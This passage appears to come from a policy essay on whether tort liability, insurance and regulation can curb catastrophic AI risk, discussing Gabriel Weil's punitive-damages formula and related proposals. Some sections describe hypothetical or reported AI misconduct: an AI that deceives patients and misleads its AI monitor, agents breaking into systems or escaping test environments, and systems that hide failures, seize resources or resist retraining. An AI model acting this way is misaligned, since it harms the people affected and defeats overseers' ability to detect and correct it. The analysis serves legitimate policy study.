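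A company's market value also overstates what its victims could collect. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and its listing later raised about $100 billion more. Most of the remaining value depends on future profits, which investors would hardly still expect after the company had caused a catastrophe. The owners would lose that value whether or not anyone sued, so they already have a reason to be careful, and liability adds less to it.

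The ceiling also means that our developer loses the same $100 billion whether an accident does $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Suppose it can afford only one of two equally priced safety measures. The first cuts the yearly chance of the smaller accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, which saves both society and the developer an average of $0.1 billion a year. The second halves the chance of the larger accident, as before, which saves society $5 billion a year but the developer only $0.05 billion. The developer does better with the first, although the second is worth fifty times as much to society.

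### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Small companies reach the limit of what they can pay well before a catastrophe. Character.AI, whose chatbots several bereaved families blamed for their children's deaths, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million in its court papers, the Indian newspaper Mint reported.

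Character.AI's bankruptcy had causes besides lawsuits. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly on computing power and the pay of AI specialists. That is about $100 million a year, as much as the highest figure it gave for all its liabilities. Google had also hired away its founders in 2024. The company might have run out of money without any lawsuits, although the suits and investigations can't have helped it find new investors.

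The cause of the bankruptcy matters less to people with unpaid claims than how much money is left. Early in 2026, Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. Other private suits remained, as did cases and investigations by American states, and Character.AI hoped to resolve them all together through the bankruptcy. Under US law, a bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Injured people are usually unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and after the costs of the bankruptcy itself.

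By 2 December the company had found buyers. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* names the main one as Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund. Disney was to pay another $20 million for a licence to the technology. The two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's lowest estimate of its liabilities. Non-cash benefits brought the main bid's total value to about $32 million. The bid left out the accounts of users under 18 after 42 state attorneys general tried to block the auction, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. A judge still had to approve the deals at a hearing set for 7 December.

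Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, the most valuable part of the company, and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is about four times the cash from the two sales. Creditors can't seize engineers as they can a factory, so an AI company may be able to pay much less than its earlier valuation suggests. Forty-one states complained that the hiring had put off other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from legal claims that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, so claims against them may still be possible.

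None of the harms in these lawsuits comes close to a catastrophe, yet a single $200 million award would have exceeded everything the company owned. Claimants did better where a richer company shared the responsibility, as Google did in the settlements.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance usually lets a company pay for losses larger than its own funds, but the largest AI developers have little of it compared with what they might owe. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which was based on Financial Times reporting. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, which Semafor reports was with authors.

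Insurers were meanwhile narrowing the policies they sell to businesses generally. In November 2025, several asked American regulators for permission to add exclusions for claims involving AI. One of them, AIG, had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. But the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* describes other insurers adding exclusions ahead of the 2026 renewals to policies for cyberattacks, professional errors, directors' liability and employment disputes. Many of these policies had covered AI by default because they did not mention it. A business with all four might now find that none covers a particular failure. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow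 Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Insurers' difficulty pricing AI risk may be temporary. Semafor points out that they also struggled to price cyberattacks in the 2010s, when they had little historical data and suffered heavy losses. They raised premiums, narrowed cover and gathered better data, and the market survived. Some insurers already sell AI-specific policies. But cyber insurers learned from a steady run of moderate losses, and insurers cannot build up a similar record of AI catastrophes.

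Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its stock-market listing that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be more than any one insurer, and perhaps all insurers together, would have the money or the skill to cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reproduces the passage. The passage remained in the amended filing of 10 November 2026, on page 53, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit against several developers.

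Companies about to go public commonly disclose a long list of risks, an expert on stock-market listings told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They have good reason to, since investors can sue over a danger that a company failed to mention. The warning is not an estimate of how much insurers could pay, but insurers' retreat from much smaller AI risks makes it easy to believe.

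Developers without insurance may still be careful, since a company that pays a $50 million claim out of its own funds has a strong reason to avoid another. But for harms above the insurance limit, victims lose a source of payment, and nobody outside the company has a financial reason to inspect its work.

### Making developers insure

One remedy is to make insurance compulsory, as American states generally do for drivers. In theory this solves the judgment-proof problem completely. If the developer in the example had to insure the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. If the insurer could see that the $1 billion safety measure was in place, it would charge $5 billion, so the developer would buy the measure because it costs less than it saves in premiums.

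No insurer could pay out $10 trillion, however, and few companies worth $100 billion could afford a yearly premium of $10 billion. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore proposes compulsory insurance with a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He suggests that a cap far above roughly $200 billion would only lead developers to do less, without making them more careful. With $200 billion of cover, the fair premium in the example is $0.2 billion. The safety measure reduces that by $0.1 billion but costs $1 billion, so the developer still won't buy it.

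Price alone is therefore not enough at any level of cover insurers could plausibly offer. Trout also wants insurance for other reasons. He argues that the developers who get furthest ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium would charge them this year for a distant loss they may not believe in. He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Because there are too few past disasters to estimate the risk from, insurers would have to study how one could happen, inspect developers and press for safer practices.

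An essay published by the research institute LawAI uses fire insurance to explain why an insurer might pay for prevention when its customers would not. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gains nothing from that protection. A company that insures the whole street does, so it has more reason to pay for fire prevention.

This depends on whether the insurer can recognise good precautions. If it can't, a careful developer pays the same premium as a careless one, and insurance may weaken the incentive to take care because the developer has less to lose. An insurer can check whether a building has sprinklers, but there is no agreed equivalent for loss of control over a model.

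### The nuclear model

Trout's precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear power stations if one accident could bankrupt them. Under the current scheme, each operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to the rest, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides on any further compensation.

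The scheme channels claims to the operator's insurance even if a supplier was at fault. Trout wants something similar for AI, with liability that is strict, limited and exclusive to the developer. Exclusive liability gives victims one party to claim from and spares insurers from covering the same disaster under several policies. It also gives everyone else less reason to take care. A hospital that ignored clear warnings about a model would pay nothing if its mistake contributed to a catastrophe. Trout thinks this is acceptable because developers are usually best placed to prevent such harm, and more so as models become more autonomous.

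Trout answers the objection that a liability cap encourages recklessness by arguing that a company's wealth already caps what it pays. A legal cap set well above that wealth, and backed by insurance, makes more money available than nominally unlimited liability. But victims or taxpayers still bear any loss beyond the cap, so the cap in effect subsidizes the most extreme part of the risk a developer creates. Trout defends this subsidy partly by arguing that advanced AI could bring large benefits to the public.

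The nuclear industry also gives the best evidence for Trout's claim that insurance can change behaviour. Specialist engineers from the industry's liability insurer inspect plants and send recommendations to the operators. A separate insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that conducts its own inspections. He recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

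That is more power than most insurers have, but federal licensing and inspection backed it. American reactors have operated under both insurance and federal regulation, so we can't tell from their record how well insurance alone would have worked. Trout himself says insurance would not fully replace regulation.

The pool would also be much smaller for AI. If five leading developers each promised to contribute $20 billion after a disaster, they would raise $100 billion, or 1% of the damage in the example. Each would gain a reason to care about the others' safety, which is an advantage in a competitive industry. However, a disaster that exposed a flaw common to all their models could ruin them all just when their contributions were due.

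### Rules that apply before the harm

The remaining remedy is to require precautions in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability with regulation on four points. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks and how to reduce them. It is also cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only after an injury, while inspectors have to visit safe and unsafe companies alike. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or might escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody could trace the injury to it. Shavell concluded that the best policy often uses both.

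Regulation avoids this limit by penalising the missing precaution instead of the disaster. Suppose a law requires the $1 billion safety measure, an inspector has an even chance each year of catching a developer that lacks it, and the fine is $3 billion. The expected fine is $1.5 billion, so complying is cheaper. A company worth $100 billion can pay the fine, and it pays while there is still time to prevent the catastrophe. Courts can do something similar by ordering a company to stop a dangerous practice, because the company can obey the order even if it could not pay damages for the disaster.

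But the regulator has to know which measure works. If it chose one that didn't reduce the risk, the developer would waste $1 billion a year and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 0.1%. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, which on Shavell's first point is a reason to prefer liability, even though the size of the possible harm is a reason to prefer regulation. The usual compromise is to require developers to test their models and disclose the results, without prescribing every safeguard. Courts might also get around the limit on what a developer can pay by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents, but they would have to do so before the catastrophe.

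### Who thinks liability is enough?

The judgment-proof problem shows that liability is insufficient for catastrophic risk, but not that liability diverts attention from it. In the example, the developer rejects the $1 billion measure because it stands to lose too little. If lawmakers protected the developer from lawsuits over chatbot deaths, the measure would be no more profitable. If they also shielded it from liability for catastrophes, the developer would lose the small financial reason it has to adopt the measure.

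Large awards for present-day harms can worsen the shortfall by leaving the developer with less to lose. If the developer paid $20 billion in damages, it would have $80 billion left, and its expected loss from catastrophe would fall from $0.1 billion to $0.08 billion a year. That drop hardly matters when the measure costs $1 billion. It could matter more for a company close to bankruptcy, which has little left to lose and might release a risky model to try to save itself.

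Liability would divert attention on a larger scale only if people thought it was sufficient and dropped other protections for that reason. A legislature might reject a testing requirement because the courts seemed to be handling the problem, or a company's directors might take a record of affordable settlements as proof that the company could afford any claim.

Weil comes closest to arguing for relying on liability. He considers it better than both detailed rules and systems in which a regulator must approve each product, and he wants it to be the "backbone" of AI governance. His main reason is that experts disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is. He argues that a legislature must settle that disagreement before it can choose suitable rules, whereas liability "scales automatically with risk" as injuries occur. This argument is strong for harms that a developer can pay for, but it fails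 for larger ones because the damages the company actually pays stop increasing with the harm.

Even so, Weil does not say liability is enough, and he mentions insurance requirements, safety testing and disclosure as measures that federal law could combine with it. He was replying to Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, who supported a ten-year federal ban on many state AI laws and thought it premature to rely on tort law for AI. The two disagreed about how much to rely on liability, but neither thought it made other protection against catastrophe unnecessary.

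## Charging for catastrophic risk through lawsuits over smaller harms

Weil is confident in liability partly because of a remedy he proposed a year earlier. In the worked example on safety spending, the developer did too little to prevent a catastrophe because b, its own stake in one, was small. Weil wants courts to raise b through lawsuits over harms that a developer can afford to pay for. If this worked, lawsuits over present-day harms would draw effort towards reducing catastrophic risk.

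Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which nobody could collect compensation. He therefore proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss to punish or deter. The developer would pay them after what Weil calls a "warning shot" or "near miss", a harm small enough to be compensated that shows how a much larger one could happen.

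### How the award would work

Weil's main illustration is a clinical trial. A company has an AI system recruit patients to test a risky new drug, and the system can't find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures people into taking part instead of reporting the shortfall. It also misleads a second AI system the company uses to monitor it. The participants fall seriously ill and sue.

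People injured by an AI system would first have to establish that the company is liable. Under negligence, they would need to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries, which is hard when nobody knows how to make such a system reliable. Weil therefore wants strict liability for the most advanced systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares the developers of these systems to the owner of a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand.

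In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury then considers how much worse the failure could have been. The company presumably thought the system was honest, or it would not have deployed it. Since it was wrong about that, it could hardly have been sure that the failure would stay this small. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant receives a hundredth of that, $20 million, in addition to the $100,000. The company therefore pays for the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens, while it still has the money.

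The general formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* by Weil (2024):

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm, at the time the developer trained or deployed the system, from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm of the kind that courts can compensate.
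- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of these elasticities over all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, everyone suffered the same kind of harm, so EP equals EA and the last fraction is 1. S is then $2 billion × $100,000 / $10 million, or $20 million.

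### What the weight does

The formula divides an incident's elasticity (EP) by the average (EA), so an elasticity of 0.2 does not necessarily mean that the developer pays a fifth of N. If a system can do only one kind of compensable harm, EP and EA are equal and the weight is 1, even if precautions against that harm do very little to prevent the catastrophe.

A weight of 0.2 is possible only when there is more than one kind of harm. Suppose N is $10 billion and a system does two kinds of harm in equal amounts. Its agents break into other companies' computers, with an elasticity of 0.9, and its chatbot gives customers bad financial advice, with an elasticity of 0.1. Dividing each elasticity by their average, 0.5, gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2, so the companies together receive $9 billion and the customers $1 billion. If both weights were 1, each group would receive $5 billion. The developer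 pays $10 billion in either case, and the elasticities determine how the money is divided among the plaintiffs.

If bad financial advice were the only compensable harm the system could do, its weight would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the customers would collect all $10 billion for a fault with little bearing on the catastrophe. Weil seems to have something closer to a discount in mind. Replying to a reader's comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), his summary of the proposal, he writes that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. Under that version, a lone incident with an elasticity of 0.2 would cost the developer $2 billion.

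### What if the incident may never happen?

The $100 billion developer in the earlier example had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, so its N is $10 billion a year. Suppose it also has a 10% chance each year of a warning incident, in which its agents commit a break-in that costs other companies $100 million.

Weil's stated goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. If a developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying, the award must be $100 billion for its expected payment to be $10 billion. The formula gives this award if CT is the expected compensable harm, as its definition requires. CT is then 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. The victims' actual losses are $100 million, ten times CT, so together they receive ten times N.

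However, Weil says a jury estimating CT need only work out how much compensable harm the system has actually done, because the company would withdraw the system after the incident. CT is then $100 million and the award is $10 billion. The developer has a 10% chance of paying it, so it expects to pay $1 billion, a tenth of the risk it creates. Weil's clinical-trial figures also use actual harm, so they charge the company for its whole risk only if such an incident was practically certain.

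Which version is used determines whether the developer buys the $1 billion safety measure from the earlier example, which halved the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the measure doesn't affect the chance of a break-in. With the $100 billion award, it lowers the developer's expected payment by $5 billion a year, so it is well worth buying. With the $10 billion award, it lowers the expected payment by only $0.5 billion, less than it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. The smaller award is enough to justify the purchase only if the chance of a warning incident is about 20% or more.

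Raising awards to make up for cases in which wrongdoers don't pay is an established idea in the economics of law. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky argued in the 1990s that if only one victim in ten sues, the one who does should receive ten times the loss. But larger awards bring back the judgment-proof problem. An award of $100 billion already takes everything this developer has. If the chance of an incident were 1%, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Halving the catastrophic risk would cut that to $500 billion, but either award would bankrupt the developer, so it would have no reason to buy the measure.

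| Yearly chance of a warning incident | Award if CT is actual harm | Expected yearly payment | Award if CT is expected harm | Expected yearly payment by a $100 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $200 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

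The table leaves out the ordinary compensation, which is small by comparison. In both versions, the developer expects to pay for less than its whole risk when a warning is unlikely to come before the catastrophe.

### Preventing the warning instead of the catastrophe

After the clinical trial, the company could try to make its system honest in general, or it could block the system from writing to patients. Either would prevent another lawsuit like this one. Only the first would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but blocking the messages is probably much cheaper.

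This is a strong form of the diversion claim because the lawsuits themselves would move effort from catastrophic risk to smaller harms. Weil himself raises this concern in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by the podcast's host, Daniel Filan. He worries about a failure mode in which companies "iron out" all the compensable cases without solving the catastrophic risk. He also calls this a Goodhart problem, after the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for improving it.

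Weil has two answers. The first is that the victims together receive punitive damages that depend on N, so a developer that reduces the small harms but leaves N alone will save on compensation but not on punitive damages, unless it eliminates the small harms altogether. The table shows when this is right. If CT is expected harm, a developer that cuts the chance of an incident from 50% to 10% still expects to pay $10 billion, because the award rises fivefold. If it cuts the chance further, to 5%, it does save money, because it can't pay the larger award. If CT is actual harm, every reduction in the chance of an incident saves money, and the cut from 50% to 10% saves $4 billion. So Weil's first answer fails if juries estimate CT in the simpler way he recommends.

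His second answer, in the reply to the reader's comment, is that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity. If blocking messages to patients is the cheapest way to prevent deceptive recruitment, the elasticity is low, so the award is small and the company gains little by blocking them. This works only if the elasticity is applied as a discount on the award, because dividing it by the average gives a lone incident a weight of 1, which is no reduction. Even with the discount, a small award gives the company little reason to reduce the catastrophic risk.

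Still, using the weight is better than treating all injuries alike. At BP's Texas City refinery, it would have led to the largest awards for leaks and releases of vapour, and very small ones for falls. That is close to what the refinery's bonus plan should have done. But the proposal doesn't cover incidents that cause no harm. If a vapour cloud drifts away without hurting anyone or damaging anything, nobody has grounds to sue, though it may be as good a warning as one that burns a worker. The same is true of an AI agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage.

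### Catastrophes that give no warning

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his method can't reduce a catastrophic risk that is unlikely to produce warning incidents. Filan pressed him on the most capable systems, which might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. No one would have grounds to sue the developer of such a system until it was too late.

Weil replied that a dangerous system might still fail in a limited way. It might have narrow goals, like the system running the clinical trial, and not avoid discovery once the trial is over. Or it might try to seize resources before it could succeed, perhaps because it expected its developer to retrain it if it waited. He added that a system that causes no near misses might closely resemble others that do, and that a developer can't be sure in advance which kind it is building.

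The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for his view, because agents that were not capable of a catastrophe failed visibly and harmed an identifiable company. It doesn't show that a more capable system would also fail early and visibly, since that system might be better at avoiding detection.

Weil argues that if a legislature announced the rule in advance, developers would respond to the prospect of an award, and in the best case nobody would ever have to pay one. For this to work, a given dangerous system need only be very likely to cause at least one incident before a catastrophe. Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, because they would average out the differences between juries. Weil agreed, though he was somewhat uncomfortable about the people who would be hurt.

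He also proposes compulsory insurance, with cover that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, to restrain developers who don't expect any incidents. This would help with developers who are merely overconfident. But insurers cap their cover, so the premium would again be far too small to reflect the whole risk. Weil believes policies top out at around $10 billion, while *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover. If the insurer also expects no warning incidents, it has no reason to charge extra for punitive damages.

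### Legal limits on punitive damages

State courts normally award punitive damages only against a defendant who acted with malice or recklessness. The company in the clinical trial may not even have been careless. Weil thinks judges have the power to drop this requirement but probably won't. He doesn't see how they could drop it for AI alone, so the change would affect all of tort law. Polinsky and Shavell's argument also implied that malice is irrelevant, and courts did not adopt it.

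A second obstacle is the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, under which the Supreme Court has struck down several large awards. The precedent that helps Weil most is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). TXO, an energy company, had made a baseless claim to another company's oil and gas rights. The victim lost only $19,000, but the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. The leading opinion borrowed the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a pair of glasses. A jury may make him pay much more than the glasses were worth. Weil says that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that never occurred, but *TXO* comes fairly close.

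Later cases are less helpful. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and indicated that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's clinical trial example, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the company would pay $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

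*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is probably the most serious obstacle, because it concerns the purpose of the award as well as its size. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Court ruled that a jury may consider danger to others when judging how badly the defendant behaved, but may not increase the award to punish the defendant for injuring people who are not in the case. The Court also said that the potential harm that counts is potential harm to the plaintiff.

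Weil's formula awards each trial participant $20 million, but nearly all of N is harm to other people. Even if the catastrophe would have killed every participant, a 0.2% chance of losing a life that US regulators value at about $10 million comes to $20,000 per participant.

Weil told Filan that a statute might solve the problem, because companies would know in advance what they could owe. That would address one of the Court's concerns, fair notice, but not obviously the objection in *Williams*. His proposal to put part of the money into an AI safety fund doesn't obviously answer that objection either, because it changes who receives the award but not the basis for it. A legislature might do better to fine developers directly for running the risk, but that would be regulation rather than tort law.

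### Putting a number on the catastrophe

If the law allowed the award, a jury would still have to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the catastrophe could happen. For each one, they would test whether the system is capable of it and, if so, how likely the system would be to do it. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum for N, since the experts will have missed some possibilities. They could also look for general warning signs, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist shutdown. Weil names METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models, as the sort of evaluators who could do this.

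The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed when it deployed the system. The incident suggests that the system was more dangerous than people thought, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the developer will now withdraw it. Weil wants the experts to ignore both effects when they estimate the probabilities, and to use the incident only to decide which possibilities to examine. But one of his arguments for liability over regulation is that a jury, having seen how the system failed, knows more than a regulator did beforehand. Under his rule, that advantage is small unless the incident uncovers evidence that the developer had or should have had at the time of deployment, such as a test result it ignored.

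Experts would disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in harm, a witness who puts the chance at one in a million implies an N of $10 million, and one who puts it at one in a thousand implies $10 billion. Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that their errors don't matter much as long as they are not biased in one direction. That is reasonable for a company that expects many such cases, but a developer may face only one. Awards that are far too high also can't fully offset awards that are far too low, because nobody can collect more than the developer owns.

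In almost every American state, damages for a death leave out what the person's life was worth to them. Relatives can claim for the income and care they have lost. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, no relatives would be left to claim, so under a strict reading of the rule, damages for human extinction would be zero. Weil doesn't expect a court to reason this way, but he wants legislatures to change the rule because otherwise N will be too low for any catastrophe whose main harm is loss of life.

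The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler rule to limit the discretion of judges and juries. A court would check the incident against a list of ways an AI system might become uncontrollable, and damages would rise by a fixed formula with the number of items that applied. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that the items have yes-or-no answers. He would accept a simplified formula if someone found a good one, and thinks a legislature could write it into a statute.

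### Charging without waiting for an incident

Trout, who proposed capped insurance for AI developers, thinks the awards Weil proposes would be unpredictable and the warning incidents they depend on may be hard to find. He also suspects developers would respond by spending on lawyers, since a strong legal team might seem a safer investment than safety research. Liability could also divert effort in this way, and this is more likely the more an award depends on which expert the jury believes.

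As an alternative, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge a fee for each large training run. The fee would reflect the chance of disaster, which the government would estimate by surveying independent experts and the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers, it would pay respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. The revenue would help fund safety research.

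A developer could not lower this fee by suppressing small incidents, and it would pay even if the catastrophe came without warning. Lawsuits over present-day harms could also still serve their ordinary purpose. But the fee depends entirely on the survey. In the running example, the developer would owe $10 billion a year, a tenth of its value, because of a probability that experts can't agree on. Weil's general objection to taxing AI risk in advance is that nobody can yet tell how dangerous a system is before it fails. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the ton because every ton does the same damage, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

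### Should tort law come first or second?

Legal scholars debated the proposal in 2024 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. In May, van der Merwe and colleagues gave tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, filling the gap until there is proper regulation and supporting regulation afterwards. If forced to choose, they would probably choose regulation, partly because of the judgment-proof problem. They also pointed out that the law develops slowly because most cases settle, and that the developers most eager to release a model may be those who most underestimate its dangers.

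Weil replied in August that tort law should be the centrepiece. He agreed that existing law fails for very large harms, but argued that his proposal for punitive damages would fix this. A legislature could announce the rules in advance instead of waiting for the courts, and compulsory insurance would involve an insurer who judges the risk more cautiously than the developer. His strongest argument is that regulators can require precautions people already know about, but nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe. A developer that must pay for whatever risk remains has a reason to look for new precautions. He rejected the Price-Anderson Act as a model because engineers already know how to run a reactor safely, so capping operators' liability does less damage there than it would for AI.

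The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, and both wanted legislatures to act. Van der Merwe and colleagues listed damages above the victim's loss, for especially risky or reckless behaviour, among the rules that legislatures might clarify. Weil conceded that regulation may be necessary for open-source models and for protection against hacking by foreign governments. The need for legislation favours van der Merwe and colleagues on the ranking, at least for catastrophic risk. Part of tort law's appeal is that it already exists, but a version that could deter a catastrophe would need new statutes, a sympathetic Supreme Court and a reliable supply of warning incidents. Weil's point about unknown precautions still holds, and it is a good reason not to let compliance with regulations shield developers from lawsuits.

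Neither side has changed its position much since. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote a guide to tort liability for large-scale AI damage, which the research organisation RAND published later in 2024. It deals mainly with existing law, and advises developers that neglecting the industry's leading safety practices increases their exposure to liability. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on California's plans for AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the suggestion that insurance could make companies pay for the harm they cause without liability. A company that can't be made to pay for a harm has little reason to insure against it.

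No court or legislature is known to have adopted Weil's proposal for punitive damages. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) reports that he was still recommending them as part of a framework at a talk in February 2026. In the interview with Filan, he said he had been talking to state legislators about parts of the plan and that many were afraid to oppose the technology companies. He also acknowledged that legislatures almost always make it harder to sue when they change tort law. He hopes AI will be an exception if lawmakers come to consider banning or pausing the most advanced systems, because requiring developers to pay for the risk would then look like the moderate option.

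## Risks that no single developer causes

Even Weil's punitive damages require an injured person to sue a particular company. Some long-run risks may never produce such a case, because the danger comes from the combined actions of many companies, customers and governments, each of which may be acting reasonably. The best conceptual argument for the diversion claim is that people may overlook dangers with no culprit or victim if lawsuits lead them to look for both whenever AI does harm.

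### Young's two models of responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the contrast behind this argument while thinking about sweatshops. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines. An American importer passed the retailer's order to a Philippine exporter, who hired a local contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. If a seamstress works 16 hours a day for less than the minimum wage, the factory owner is the obvious person to blame, but he can say, sometimes truthfully, that he would lose the order to a cheaper factory if he paid her more.

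Under what Young calls the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Strict liability does not require fault, but it still assigns responsibility to a particular party. The model applies mostly to past events, and it separates those who must pay from everyone else.

Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, including retailers and shoppers who have broken no rule. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people must act together to meet it, because one shopper's boycott doesn't change conditions in the factory. People with more power over the system bear more responsibility.

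Young thinks that the first model can obscure the second. Finding one party guilty implies that the others are not. A court also treats the harm as a departure from normal conditions, so it asks what the factory owner did wrong and takes the poverty and price competition around him for granted. People who feel accused look for someone else to blame, which is easy when others really did contribute. Punishing one factory may also change little because, as Young observes, two more are likely to open elsewhere for each one that closes.

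Suppose a jury finds that a company released a chatbot after too little testing. The verdict may make its competitors look careful, even if they tested just as little. It may also keep people from questioning the industry's usual release schedule, which could be the larger danger. These effects depend on how people react to verdicts, and Young offers general observations about blame, not a study. A verdict against one company can also frighten the others into testing more, and Young grants that liability often has this deterrent purpose.

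### The last step in the causal chain

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made a similar complaint about AI policy. Analysts had sorted the risks into misuse, such as a forged video that disrupts an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They argued that both categories tend to cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They wanted analysts to also take what they called a structural perspective, asking how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes the technology.

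Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to cause the war. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped one country to track another's hidden missile submarines, the second country might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, before it lost them.

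A risk is structural in their sense if it would stay much the same even if any one person had behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

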